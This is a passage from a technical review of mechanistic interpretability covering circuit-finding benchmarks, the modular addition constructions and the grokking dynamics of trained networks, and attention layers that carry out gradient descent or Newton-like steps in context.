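where ∅ is the network with every part replaced. A circuit that matches the full model has f = 1. Each tool proposes circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards, and its score is the average distance between f and 1. Here are some of the results on the name task:

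| Method | Area under the ROC curve, known circuit (higher is better) | Distance, GPT-2 (lower is better) | Distance, Qwen 2.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact swapping of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
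| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask on edges | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

A method's score on the known circuit is a poor guide to its score on GPT-2. Across all ten methods that Mueller and colleagues ran on both, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about zero, rising to about 0.35 if exact swapping is left out. For Qwen, the correlation is much higher, at about 0.65. Integrated gradients over inputs, which Mueller and colleagues judge the best method overall on language models, had only middling scores on the known circuit.

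These comparisons use only one network whose algorithm is known, and a gap such as 0.71 to 0.81 might not appear on a second one. The two scores also measure different things, since a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour without containing the right edges.

MIB has no entry for ACDC, so it doesn't test whether ACDC keeps the lead over subnetwork probing that it had in InterpBench. Plain attribution patching seems to have a real weakness, but a smaller one than its last place in InterpBench suggested. In MIB it is among the better methods on the language models and matches integrated gradients on GPT-2. On Qwen, however, it scores 0.15, while integrated gradients scores 0.02 or less (lower is better).

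Later rankings rely even more on behaviour. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition that used MIB. The most successful entries combined existing tools. One team averaged the scores of four methods, and another discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign when they resampled the data. Both matched or slightly beat the earlier methods on most of the language-model tasks they entered, so we know that their circuits behave more like the full models. But none of the new methods has a score on the known circuit, so we don't know whether the circuits they find are closer to the algorithms those models use.

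By 2026, researchers were suspicious of any single ranking of methods. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library for finding and checking circuits, reports several measures because the choice between zeroing, averaging and swapping can reverse the ranking. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes a network trained to find circuits in other networks. The researchers needed known circuits as training examples and had to extend InterpBench to get enough variety. They knew of no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real transformers.

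MIB's second track tests whether a tool can find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the carry in addition. In 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so there is a 1 to carry, while in 30 + 47 there is none. Swapping the second carry into the first sum should change the answer from 42 to 32. Mueller and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which learns directions in the activations that respond correctly to such swaps. At the best layer of Llama, its swaps gave the predicted answer 65% of the time, and in Gemma 2 only 35%. Either the tool failed to find the carry, or the models don't add by carrying as people do. Testing the tool on a network built to carry would rule out the second explanation.

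In the same track, sparse autoencoder features were no better than plain neurons for locating variables. This can't yet be confirmed on networks with known circuits. Gupta and colleagues left autoencoders out of their tests because their networks have too few features to test them fairly.

### When several circuits are right

Scoring a tool against a known circuit assumes that only one circuit is correct. Méloux and colleagues exhaustively searched a small exclusive-or network and found 85 circuits that could each compute exclusive-or on their own. A benchmark that accepted only one of them would penalize a tool for finding any of the other 84.

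Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on many small networks with two hidden layers, each trained on one logic function. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from a circuit rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one such explanation. When they started from candidate algorithms instead, fewer than 2% of the networks had just one perfect fit. Preferring the simplest circuit did not narrow the choice to one.

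They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and searched its last few layers, which alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any circuit for the whole network that ends in one of these could end in any of the others instead.

Language models may be less ambiguous than small networks. Training one small network on several logic functions reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions, and language models do many things at once. Méloux and colleagues also counted a circuit as valid if it gave the right answers with everything else removed, which is a fairly weak test. As one remedy, they suggest requiring some causal justification for leaving out each part.

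The strictness loss does something similar, but during training. It produces a network in which no part outside the intended circuit responds to the input in a way that affects the output, which rules out most rival circuits. This makes the scoring fair, but it also makes InterpBench networks unusual, because ordinary training doesn't discourage a second route to the same answer. In GPT-2, Gupta and colleagues found that some heads outside the accepted name circuit had larger effects than some inside it. They suspect that the real computation is more spread out or has more backup components.

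Méloux and colleagues allow that when several explanations of a model are valid, any of them may be enough for someone who wants to predict or steer it. A single explanation is not enough for someone checking whether the model uses a forbidden piece of information, because one valid circuit might use that information and another might not.

### When does failing an easy test condemn a tool?

Lindner and colleagues called tests on compiled networks a minimum bar for interpretability tools. Gupta and colleagues go further, arguing that a tool that can't find the right circuits in InterpBench won't give faithful results on the best language models. That follows only if the test network is easier than a language model in every respect that affects the tool's performance. InterpBench networks are smaller and perform simpler tasks, but that doesn't make them easier for every tool.

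ACDC's low scores on Tracr are the clearest false alarm, because its output was correct by a slightly different standard from the answer key's. Plain attribution patching is a mixed case, since the flat gradients were unusually severe but the weakness was real. Exact swapping is the hardest to judge. It scored 0.28 on MIB's known circuit, below random scores, but was the best method on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples because it is so slow, but noise from a small sample should pull a score towards the random level, not below it. The same method also did badly on Qwen, so its success on GPT-2 was not a good reason to ignore the low score on the known circuit.

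Researchers can check whether the tool or the test caused a failure by changing the suspicious feature of the test and running it again. Miller and colleagues did this when they corrected the answer key. To check the gradients, one could stop training the InterpBench networks a little earlier and see whether attribution patching recovers. If it doesn't, the gradients don't explain the failure. This experiment is hard to do on a language model because nobody can change one feature while keeping the algorithm fixed.

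Conmy and colleagues ran their tools on networks with reset weights, which could no longer do the task and so had no circuit to find. Both older methods could still select parts that improved the match with the network's output when the other parts' activations were set to zero. This suggests that they are more prone than the newer method to finding circuits that don't exist.

Networks with redundant parts would also make a fair test. Suppose that two heads each copy the right answer to the output, and either is enough. Swapping out one changes nothing because the other still works, so a tool that judges every edge separately gives both a score of zero. ACDC would remove the first head it tried, then be unable to remove the second, and would report only half of the circuit. A designer could easily build such a network by hand, and if GPT-2 also has redundant parts, a tool's failure on this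 network couldn't be excused by calling the case unnatural. The existing benchmarks mostly avoid this difficulty. Tracr doesn't need to implement the same step twice, and the later InterpBench networks were trained specifically not to have backups.

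## Modular addition: a formula for the weights and what training finds

For modular addition, we have both a formula for the weights and a detailed description of trained networks, and the two look much alike. Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number p, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. The two inputs and the answer can each take p values, so the whole task is a table with p² entries. Unlike ordinary addition, it has no carries. A network is trained on some of the entries and must predict the rest.

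### Grokking

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the table for p = 113. It soon got every training example right but did badly on the other 70%. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues, who first reported this kind of late and sudden generalisation in 2022, called it grokking.

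### Gromov's formula

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, found grokking in a simpler network and wrote down weights that solve the task. The network has one hidden layer and no biases, and its neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU. It receives the numbers n and m as one-hot vectors. A neuron's input weights are therefore two lists of p numbers, and n and m each pick one entry. The neuron also has an output weight for every possible answer q. Gromov makes all three lists waves:

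- weight for n: cos(2πkn/p + φ₁)
- weight for m: cos(2πkm/p + φ₂)
- weight for q: cos(2πkq/p + φ₁ + φ₂)

The whole number k is the neuron's frequency, the number of times the wave repeats between 0 and p. The phases φ₁ and φ₂ shift the waves sideways. They vary randomly from neuron to neuron, but the phase of the output wave must be their sum. For odd p there are (p − 1)/2 distinct frequencies, and a wide network has many neurons with each one.

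Call the three angles A, B and C. The neuron computes (cos A + cos B)², and the product-to-sum identity

cos A · cos B = ½ cos(A + B) + ½ cos(A − B)

turns this into

1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

The output weight multiplies everything by cos C, and the same identity splits each product again. One of the resulting terms is

½ cos(A + B − C) = ½ cos(2πk(n + m − q)/p)

Here the phases in A + B cancel the phase in C, so all neurons of frequency k contribute the same wave, which is highest when q is the right answer. For a wrong q, the waves of different frequencies partly cancel each other.

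All the other terms keep a random phase. For example, cos 2A produces a wave that would peak at the wrong answer 2n, but its phase is φ₁ − φ₂, so its shift varies from neuron to neuron. With N neurons, the sum of such waves grows roughly like √N, while the wanted wave grows like N. The formula is therefore approximate and gets more accurate as the network gets wider.

### Adding modulo 5 with twelve neurons

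Evenly spaced phases can cancel exactly. For p = 5 there are two frequencies, and six neurons per frequency are enough. If we number the six from j = 0 to 5, one choice that works is φ₁ = 60° × j and φ₂ = 240° × j.

Suppose the network has to add 3 and 4, so that the right answer is 2. The neuron with k = 1 and j = 0 has input weights cos 216° = −0.81 and cos 288° = 0.31. They add up to −0.5, and the square is 0.25. Multiplying by the neuron's output weights gives the first row of this table:

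| Contribution to answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron (k = 1, j = 0) | 0.25 | 0.08 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.08 |
| All six neurons with k = 1 | −2.43 | 0.93 | 3.00 | 0.93 | −2.43 |
| All six neurons with k = 2 | 0.93 | −2.43 | 3.00 | −2.43 | 0.93 |
| Whole network | −1.50 | −1.50 | 6.00 | −1.50 | −1.50 |

The first neuron alone would give the answer 0. The six neurons with k = 1 together give 2, but 1 and 3 are close runners-up. For k = 2, the runners-up are 0 and 4, so all the wrong answers have equally low totals.

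### How trained networks compare

Gromov trained networks of this kind on about half of the table, using plain gradient descent as well as more elaborate methods. After grokking, their weights were waves too. To measure how clean the waves were, Gromov used the inverse participation ratio (IPR), which comes from physics. It requires splitting a neuron's weights into frequencies and finding the share s of the total squared amplitude that each frequency contributes. The ratio is then

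IPR = Σ s²

A pure wave has an IPR of 1, while weights spread evenly over all 48 frequencies for p = 97 would have an IPR of 1/48. In the trained networks, the average IPR rose throughout training, and the rise sped up sharply around the time of grokking. It never quite reached the formula's value, so some noise remained in the weights. More data and longer training reduced this noise.

The IPR does not measure phases, and a network of pure waves with the wrong phases would fail the task. So Gromov checked the phases separately and found that the output phase was usually close to φ₁ + φ₂. The trained networks needed fewer neurons than the formula to reach 100% accuracy. The formula's phases are random, whereas gradient descent can adjust the phases together so that the unwanted terms cancel better.

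*Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* (Tian, 2024) compares the weights much more closely. Tian builds exact solutions from small, incomplete ones. To combine two sets of neurons, Tian pairs every neuron in one set with every neuron in the other and adds their phases. The value of each unwanted term in the combined set is the product of its values in the two original sets, so it is zero if it is zero in either of them.

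For example, in the network for p = 5, three neurons together cancel every unwanted wave except the two that peak at 2n and 2m. Both input phases are 0° in the first neuron, 120° in the second and 240° in the third. A pair of neurons cancels the remaining two waves if their first input phases differ by 180° and their second input phases are equal. Combining the set of three with the pair gives 3 × 2 = 6 neurons per frequency.

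There is also a 2 × 2 solution, with four neurons per frequency. Each group of four leaves an error that is the same for every input, and a single group of six neurons can be adjusted to cancel all these errors. For p = 127, such a mixed network needs 254 neurons, while memorising the table in Tian's framework takes 127² = 16,129.

Tian then trained networks with 512 neurons for p = 23, 71 and 127, and sorted the surviving neurons into groups by frequency. About 95% of the groups matched one of the constructions, with small errors. The four-neuron solution accounted for 47% of the groups that could be broken down this way at p = 23, and for 83% at p = 127. Because the 95% refers to groups, and each network has between 11 and 63 of them, many networks may contain at least one group that doesn't fit.

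For these two-layer networks, then, the agreement between formula and training goes unusually far:

- Outputs: both give the right answer for the whole table, provided that the network is wide enough and training succeeds.
- Algorithm: both add up waves that line up only at the right answer.
- Encoding: in both, each hidden neuron carries a wave of essentially one frequency.
- Weights: the individual numbers differ, because every training run ends with its own phases and its own order of neurons. Apart from these and a few other free choices, most of Tian's groups match even here.

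However, the details depend on the training set-up. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) also trained 512 neurons for p = 23, but with ReLUs and a different loss. They found all 512 in use at similar strength, with phases spread evenly around the circle. This is closer to Gromov's formula than to Tian's groups of four or six neurons per frequency.

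They also found why a formula for neurons that square their input describes ReLU networks so well. After training, they replaced the ReLU with other functions without changing any weights. The network still got everything right with |x|, x² or x⁴, but its accuracy fell to about 4%, roughly the level of guessing, with x or x³. A ReLU is the sum of x/2 and |x|/2. The x/2 terms cancel across neurons with evenly spread phases, which leaves |x|/2, and this is symmetric about zero, as x² is.

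### Multiplication and longer sums

Gromov had seen networks learn modular multiplication but had no formula for it. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (Doshi et al., 2024) gave one by turning multiplication into addition, as logarithms do. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 starting from 2⁰ are 1, 2, 4 and 3, and then they repeat. Every number except 0 is therefore a power of 2, and multiplying two nonzero numbers means adding their exponents modulo 4. For 3 × 4, the exponents are 3 and 2, which add up to 1 modulo 4. The answer is 2¹ = 2, which matches 12 modulo 5. So a multiplication network is an addition network with its weights in a different order, plus one neuron to handle zero.

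When Doshi and colleagues put the weights of trained multiplication networks into this order, they found that most of the neurons were periodic. This shows how a construction can help, since someone looking for waves in the original order could easily have missed them.

They also extended the formula to sums of many terms. With S terms, each neuron raises its input to the power S, which produces far more unwanted waves, so the network's width must grow exponentially with S. Networks with 5,000 neurons, trained to add four numbers modulo 11, also learned periodic weights.

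### Clock and Pizza

Nanda and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, reading an algorithm from a trained transformer. Its first step places each number a on a circle, at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p. The attention heads and the MLP then add the two angles with the help of

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

and the matching identity for the sine. Finally, the output weights produce cos w(a + b − c) for every possible answer c and add up the results for different frequencies.

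This is the wave that Gromov's formula produces, but the transformer used only five of the 56 possible frequencies. Removing those five reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. These results are stronger evidence than a resemblance between weights because they show that the network depends on the waves.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this algorithm the Clock and found that it had a rival. They trained similar transformers for p = 59, but in some of them they fixed the attention so that it could not depend on the input. Such a network can't easily multiply cos wa by cos wb. It instead takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. If the numbers are at angles α and β, the halfway point is

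cos((α − β)/2) · (cos((α + β)/2), sin((α + β)/2))

Its direction reveals half of the sum, except that the first factor may be negative and flip the point to the opposite side. An absolute value, which ReLUs can easily compute, takes care of the flip. Zhong and colleagues named this algorithm the Pizza, because each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the circle. The outputs of the two algorithms are

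- Clock: cos w(a + b − c)
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

The Pizza's extra factor is close to zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. Networks solve this by using several circles with different frequencies, because different pairs are opposite on each circle. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from a Pizza network, it got 33% of the answers right. With three circles left, it got 91%.

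With only one circle left in place, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in this network's outputs, and the Clock formula explained 75%. Someone who tested only the Clock formula might have taken 75% for a decent fit with some noise. Small changes in width or attention strength could switch a network from one algorithm to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves instead of circles.

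The Pizza's weakness also appears in two-layer networks that use the same weights for both inputs, as those of He and colleagues do. The two input phases are then always equal, so the waves that peak at 2n and 2m have phase φ₁ − φ₂ = 0 in every neuron and can't cancel. He and colleagues proved that with squaring neurons and all frequencies and phases evenly represented, these false peaks are half as high as the true one. An identity connects the two results:

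cos²(w(n − m)/2) · cos w(n + m − q) = ½ cos w(n + m − q) + ¼ cos w(2n − q) + ¼ cos w(2m − q)

The left side is the Pizza's output with a square instead of an absolute value, and the right side has the true peak and the two false ones. The correct answer still gets nearly all the probability if the weights are large enough.

### One scheme behind both?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are versions of the same algorithm. The argument starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that if a modulus is a product of numbers without common factors, such as 91 = 7 × 13, the remainders from dividing by those numbers determine the remainder from dividing by the modulus. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided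 by 13. One can therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately, then finding the one answer that fits both results.

A periodic neuron can do part of this work. For p = 66, a wave of frequency 6 repeats every 11 numbers, so the neuron's response depends only on the remainder after division by 11 and is the same for 0, 11, 22 and so on. For p = 67, a prime, a wave of the same frequency repeats every 11.17 numbers, but it is still close to its peak at 0, 11, 22, 34, 45 and 56. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. In their account, each frequency narrows the answer to one of these sets, and a few frequencies together leave only the right answer.

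They proved that the number of frequencies needed for a large lead over the wrong answers grows only logarithmically with p. For p = 113, their bound implies that six random frequencies will, with 90% probability, give the right answer a lead of at least a tenth of the maximum output. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used five. The number of frequencies in trained networks followed the logarithmic trend across many moduli. For p = 66, the networks tended to use frequencies that divide the modulus, for which the sets are exact.

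The kind of network Gromov studied, with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs, is an exception because it learns all of the roughly p/2 frequencies. Adding a second hidden layer or a trainable embedding reduced the number of learned frequencies to a handful. McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

Whether this makes Clock and Pizza the same algorithm depends on how much detail "algorithm" is meant to include. Any neuron whose weights form a wave is active on something like an approximate coset, so finding such neurons only weakly supports the theory. Its predictions about the number and choice of frequencies are better tests. The theory also leaves out differences that matter for predicting errors. When only one circle is left, a Pizza network fails on opposite pairs, but a Clock network does not. Like the exclusive-or network, these transformers have more than one correct description, and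 only the more detailed one can be used to predict these errors.

### Why training finds waves

Gromov's derivation proves that the formula solves the task, but, as *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) notes, it doesn't prove that gradient descent has to find the formula. Experiments show that training often gets close, but the theory explaining why is recent and incomplete.

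Nanda and colleagues showed that the jump in accuracy is less sudden than it looks. They tracked how well the transformer did with only its five key frequencies and how well it did without them, and both measures changed steadily before the jump. The network first memorises the training examples, then builds the periodic circuit while the memorised answers are still there. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumps in the last phase, when weight decay removes the memorised part. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a related explanation by Varma and colleagues, in which weight decay favours the periodic circuit because it is more efficient. Varma and colleagues correctly predicted from this that a network could lose its ability to generalise.

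For the two-layer network, He and colleagues traced how each neuron ends up with one frequency. With small random initial weights, every neuron starts as a mixture of all frequencies, and these grow independently at first. A frequency grows faster if its amplitude is larger and if its output phase is closer to the sum of its input phases. In the simplest case, with aligned phases and equal amplitudes x in all three lists, the equations reduce to

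dx/dt = Cx² − λx

where C is a constant and λ is the strength of weight decay. Suppose that λ is zero and that two frequencies start at 0.02 and 0.01. By the time the first has reached 0.2, the second has only reached 0.018, so a lead of two to one has become eleven to one. If λ is above zero, amplitudes below λ/C shrink instead of growing.

Wang and colleagues saw both effects, as most neurons faded away and the few that grew had one dominant frequency. They trained with 10% of the labels replaced by random ones. Without weight decay, the network memorised all the training labels and got none of the unseen pairs right. With a suitable amount of weight decay, it learned to add and ignored the random labels, but with twice as much it failed to learn at all. Weight decay isn't always necessary, since Gromov's networks grokked without it. The activation function also matters. Networks using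 tanh, which has no x² component near zero, generalised very poorly.

This doesn't explain why the winning patterns are waves. He and colleagues assumed that frequencies were the right thing to track, while Wang and colleagues derived them from the training data. For a fixed n, the right answers are the values of m shifted by n places around the circle. Complex waves are the patterns that such a shift only multiplies by a constant, so each frequency can grow without affecting the others. For exclusive-or on the bits of numbers from 0 to 63, the same reasoning predicts the Hadamard patterns, made up of +1 and −1, and trained networks developed them.

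The derivation covers only the largest terms in the early stage of training, while the weights are small. In a test with p = 7, about half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the simplified equations correctly predicted that frequency for 93% of them. There are only three possible frequencies, so random guessing would have been right a third of the time.

Some of Tian's other constructions also solve the task but never appeared in a trained network. *Why Neural Network Can Discover Symbolic Structures with Gradient-based Training* (2025), which generalises Tian's theory, acknowledges that there may be further solutions outside the theory. Tian proved that if a large solution combines a smaller one with another set of neurons, the network can move from the larger to the smaller without increasing the loss, so weight decay favours the smaller. It is still unknown whether such a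 path leads away from the memorising solution.

For some other tasks in modular arithmetic, training doesn't find a solution. Gromov's networks never got above 1% accuracy on unseen pairs for n³ + nm² + m. Doshi and colleagues can build networks by hand for any such polynomial. A separate small multiplication network computes each term, a softmax turns each result into a nearly one-hot vector, and an addition network adds the results. They conjecture that ordinary training succeeds only on functions of the form h(g₁(n) + g₂(m)), which need just one addition, and their experiments fit this. They suggest training small networks separately on multiplication and addition, then joining them by hand.

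## Learning from examples in the prompt: a hand-built step of gradient descent

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. If the prompt lists three English words with their French translations, followed by a fourth English word, the model will usually translate the fourth. Researchers call this in-context learning, and one explanation is that the network runs a learning algorithm on the examples as it reads them. In the simplest setting, a hand-designed attention layer does this, and training finds nearly the same weights. It is much less clear whether anything similar happens in language models.

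### Regression inside a prompt

Most of this work uses linear regression instead of language. The prompt contains N pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N) and a query x. Every y_i equals w·x_i, where w is a hidden vector of coefficients, and the network has to predict w·x. Each prompt has its own w, so the network must infer it from the examples and can't memorise it during training.

Gradient descent would start from a guess W and try to reduce the squared error

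L(W) = (1/2N) Σ (W x_i − y_i)²

One step with learning rate η changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (W x_i − y_i) x_iᵀ

If the first guess is W = 0, the prediction for the query after one step is

ΔW x = (η/N) Σ y_i (x_i·x)

Each known answer y_i contributes to the prediction in proportion to the dot product of its input x_i with the query x. An attention head without softmax, called linear attention, computes the same thing if its keys are the x_i, its values are the y_i and its query vector is x.

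### The construction

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, turned this observation into weights. Each token holds an input and its answer, (x_j, y_j). In the matrices below, the first row and column of blocks belong to x and the second to y. I is the identity matrix, W₀ the initial guess and P the matrix that the layer applies to its output:

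```
W_K = W_Q = | I  0 |      W_V = | 0    0 |      P = (η/N) · I
            | 0  0 |            | W₀  −I |
```

The keys and queries contain only the inputs. The value of example i is (0, W₀x_i − y_i), which is the error of the current guess on that example. The layer therefore adds to token j

P Σ v_i (k_i·q_j) = (0, (η/N) Σ (W₀x_i − y_i)(x_i·x_j)) = (0, −ΔW x_j)

The query token starts as (x, −W₀x) and ends as (x, −(W₀ + ΔW)x). Flipping the sign of its second entry gives the prediction after one step of gradient descent.

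The layer changes each answer from y_j to y_j − ΔW x_j instead of storing new coefficients, where ΔW is the change that one step of gradient descent would make to the coefficients. The old coefficients have the same error on the changed answers as the new coefficients would have on the original ones, so a second copy of the layer performs a second step of gradient descent.

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query is 3. The hidden coefficient is 2, so the right answer is 6. With W₀ = 0 and η = 0.2, each layer multiplies its sum by η/N = 0.1. In the first layer, the values are −2 and −4, and the query's scores are 1·3 = 3 and 2·3 = 6. The sum is (−2)·3 + (−4)·6 = −30, so the layer adds −3 to the query token.

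| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Query token | Prediction | Implied coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | (3, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| After one layer | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, −3) | 3 | 1 |
| After two layers | (1, 0.5) | (2, 1) | (3, −4.5) | 4.5 | 1.5 |

A learning rate of 0.4 would have given 6 after one layer. But the learning rate is part of the weights, so it has to suit every prompt, and the same rate would overshoot badly if the examples were twice as large.

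### What a trained layer learns

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single linear attention layer, starting from small random weights and using new prompts at every step. Most of their prompts had ten examples with ten-dimensional inputs. They compared the result with the hand-designed layer, after tuning its one free number, the learning rate, on 10,000 prompts. The comparison had three main parts:

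- Predictions: on 10,000 new prompts, the two layers gave almost the same answers and had the same average loss.
- Sensitivity: they measured how much each layer's prediction changes when the query changes slightly. For a linear predictor, this reveals the coefficients it is using. The two sets of coefficients were almost perfectly aligned.
- Interpolation: they averaged the weights of the two layers. If the layers had reached the same answers by different mechanisms, the average would probably have worked badly. It had the same loss as the originals.

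Only the products PW_V and W_KᵀW_Q affect the output, and multiplying the first by any nonzero number while dividing the second by it leaves the output unchanged. Von Oswald and colleagues corrected for this before averaging, and the match was then visible in plots of the matrices. The trained and hand-built layers thus agree on all four levels, from outputs to weights. They agree more closely than in modular addition, where each training run ends with different phases.

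The two layers also got worse at the same rate on inputs larger than those in training, because the learning rate was too high for such inputs.

However, a single linear attention layer can only add up products of token entries. One gradient step is a natural thing to build from those, and the layer can't do much else. With W₀ = 0, the layer can be described equally well as a kernel smoother, which predicts an average of the known answers, weighted by how similar each input is to the query. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the description is too limited for several layers, which can update the answers repeatedly.

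The result doesn't depend on attention either. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) found that an older type of network, which reads its input one item at a time, learns the same step in a more compressed form.

The format of the tokens matters more. In a language model's prompt, an input and its answer would usually be separate tokens. When von Oswald and colleagues separated them, a two-layer network matched only one step of gradient descent and took about ten times as long to train. Just before the network's loss dropped, its first layer became sensitive to the next token. They took this as evidence that the first layer copies each answer into the same token as its input, so that the second layer can take the gradient step. Training failed without softmax in the copying layer.

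### Why training finds the step

In 2023, three groups proved that the match was not a coincidence. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, studied prompts with noisy answers. The best predictor is then ridge regression, a form of least squares that favours small coefficients. They showed that the layer's loss is a constant plus the average squared distance between its implied coefficients and those of ridge regression. Ridge regression requires inverting a matrix, which one linear layer can't do, and the closest the layer can get is one gradient step from zero. One step is still the best the layer can do if the answers come from a nonlinear function, such as a random neural network. The step is then towards the best linear fit.

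These results assume that the inputs vary equally in all directions. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, allowed a different variance λ_i in each direction. The best layer then has a separate learning rate for each:

η_i = 1 / ( λ_i (N + 1)/N + (1/N) Σ λ_k )

This is called preconditioned gradient descent. Dividing by roughly the variance stops the most variable directions from dominating, and the sum over all directions makes the steps smaller when examples are scarce. With N examples in d dimensions and a variance of 1 in every direction, the formula reduces to N/(N + d + 1). In ten dimensions, this is 0.48 for ten examples and 0.99 for a thousand examples. For two examples in one dimension, it is 0.5. In the worked example, that rate would give a coefficient of 2.5 instead of 2, because the best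 rate on average isn't the best for every prompt.

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) proved in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* that training reaches this optimum, at least for an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps and a suitable random start. So for this one layer we have a construction, a proof that it is optimal and a proof that training finds it, which is far more than we have for most hand-designed networks.

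The trained layer's learning rates, however, suit only inputs like those in its training data. If those had a variance of 1 and a long new prompt has inputs with a variance of 4, the predictions come out about four times too large. Zhang and colleagues showed that training on prompts with many different variances doesn't fix this in a single linear layer. Larger transformers with softmax did better, which suggests that they do more than this step of gradient descent.

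### Deeper networks and Newton's method

With several layers, von Oswald and colleagues expected to find several steps of gradient descent, but their trained networks did better than that. The networks matched a variant they called GD++, which also changes the inputs at every layer:

x_j ← x_j − γ XXᵀ x_j

Here the columns of X are the example inputs, and γ is a small number. The change helps when the loss curves much more sharply in one direction than in another, because a learning rate small enough for the steep direction makes progress slow along the shallow one. GD++ turns a curvature of λ into λ(1 − γλ)². With γ = 0.05, for example, curvatures of 10 and 1 become 2.5 and about 0.9, so their ratio falls from 10 to less than 3.

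When the network applied the same layer twice, the researchers could still average its weights with those of a hand-designed version of GD++ without increasing the loss. A network with five different layers also gave nearly the same predictions as GD++ once they tuned η and γ separately for each step. But averaging the weights increased the loss, perhaps because the simple correction for scale no longer worked. The theory is also weaker for most deeper networks. Ahn and colleagues proved only that certain solutions resembling gradient descent lie where the loss is flat or almost flat, not that they are the best.

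Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, proposed a different algorithm. Second-order methods use the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. One of them, iterative Newton, improves an estimate M of the inverse of S = XXᵀ by repeating

M ← 2M − MSM

and multiplies M by Σ x_i y_i to get the coefficients. In the worked example, S is 1² + 2² = 5 and Σ x_i y_i is 10. Starting from M = 0.1, which gives the same coefficient as the first gradient step, the two methods compare as follows:

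| Estimate of the coefficient (true value 2) | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, η = 0.2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| Iterative Newton | 1 | 1.5 | 1.875 | 1.992 |

Each step of gradient descent halves the remaining error, while each step of Newton's method squares the relative error, so the gap between the methods grows quickly.

Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with softmax, modelled on GPT-2, on prompts with up to 40 examples in 20 dimensions. They then froze it and fitted a separate output step to every layer to see what each layer could already predict. From about the third layer to the ninth, each layer made as much progress as three iterations of Newton's method, and some layers made as much as hundreds of gradient steps. When the inputs had 100 times as much variance in some directions as in others, gradient descent needed about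 2,000 steps, but the transformer still matched 21 Newton iterations, as it had with equal variances.

This is strong evidence against plain gradient descent in such a network, but it doesn't identify the algorithm, because it comes from comparing predictions, and those of BFGS, another second-order method, matched the network's similarly. Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method. They also built a transformer that runs Newton's method, but it has no softmax and performs one iteration per layer, compared with about three in the trained network. The gradient descent and second-order accounts may also be more similar than their names suggest. GD++ already corrects for curvature, and in 2024 Vladymyrov and colleagues found that a variant of gradient descent can match the speed of Newton's method.

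Transformers can represent both gradient descent and second-order methods such as Newton's, so more constructions won't settle which kind trained models use. In *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) showed that two layers of linear attention can perform one Newton step for inverting a matrix. They also extended second-order methods to logistic regression, which predicts one of two categories.

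### Softmax and reading order

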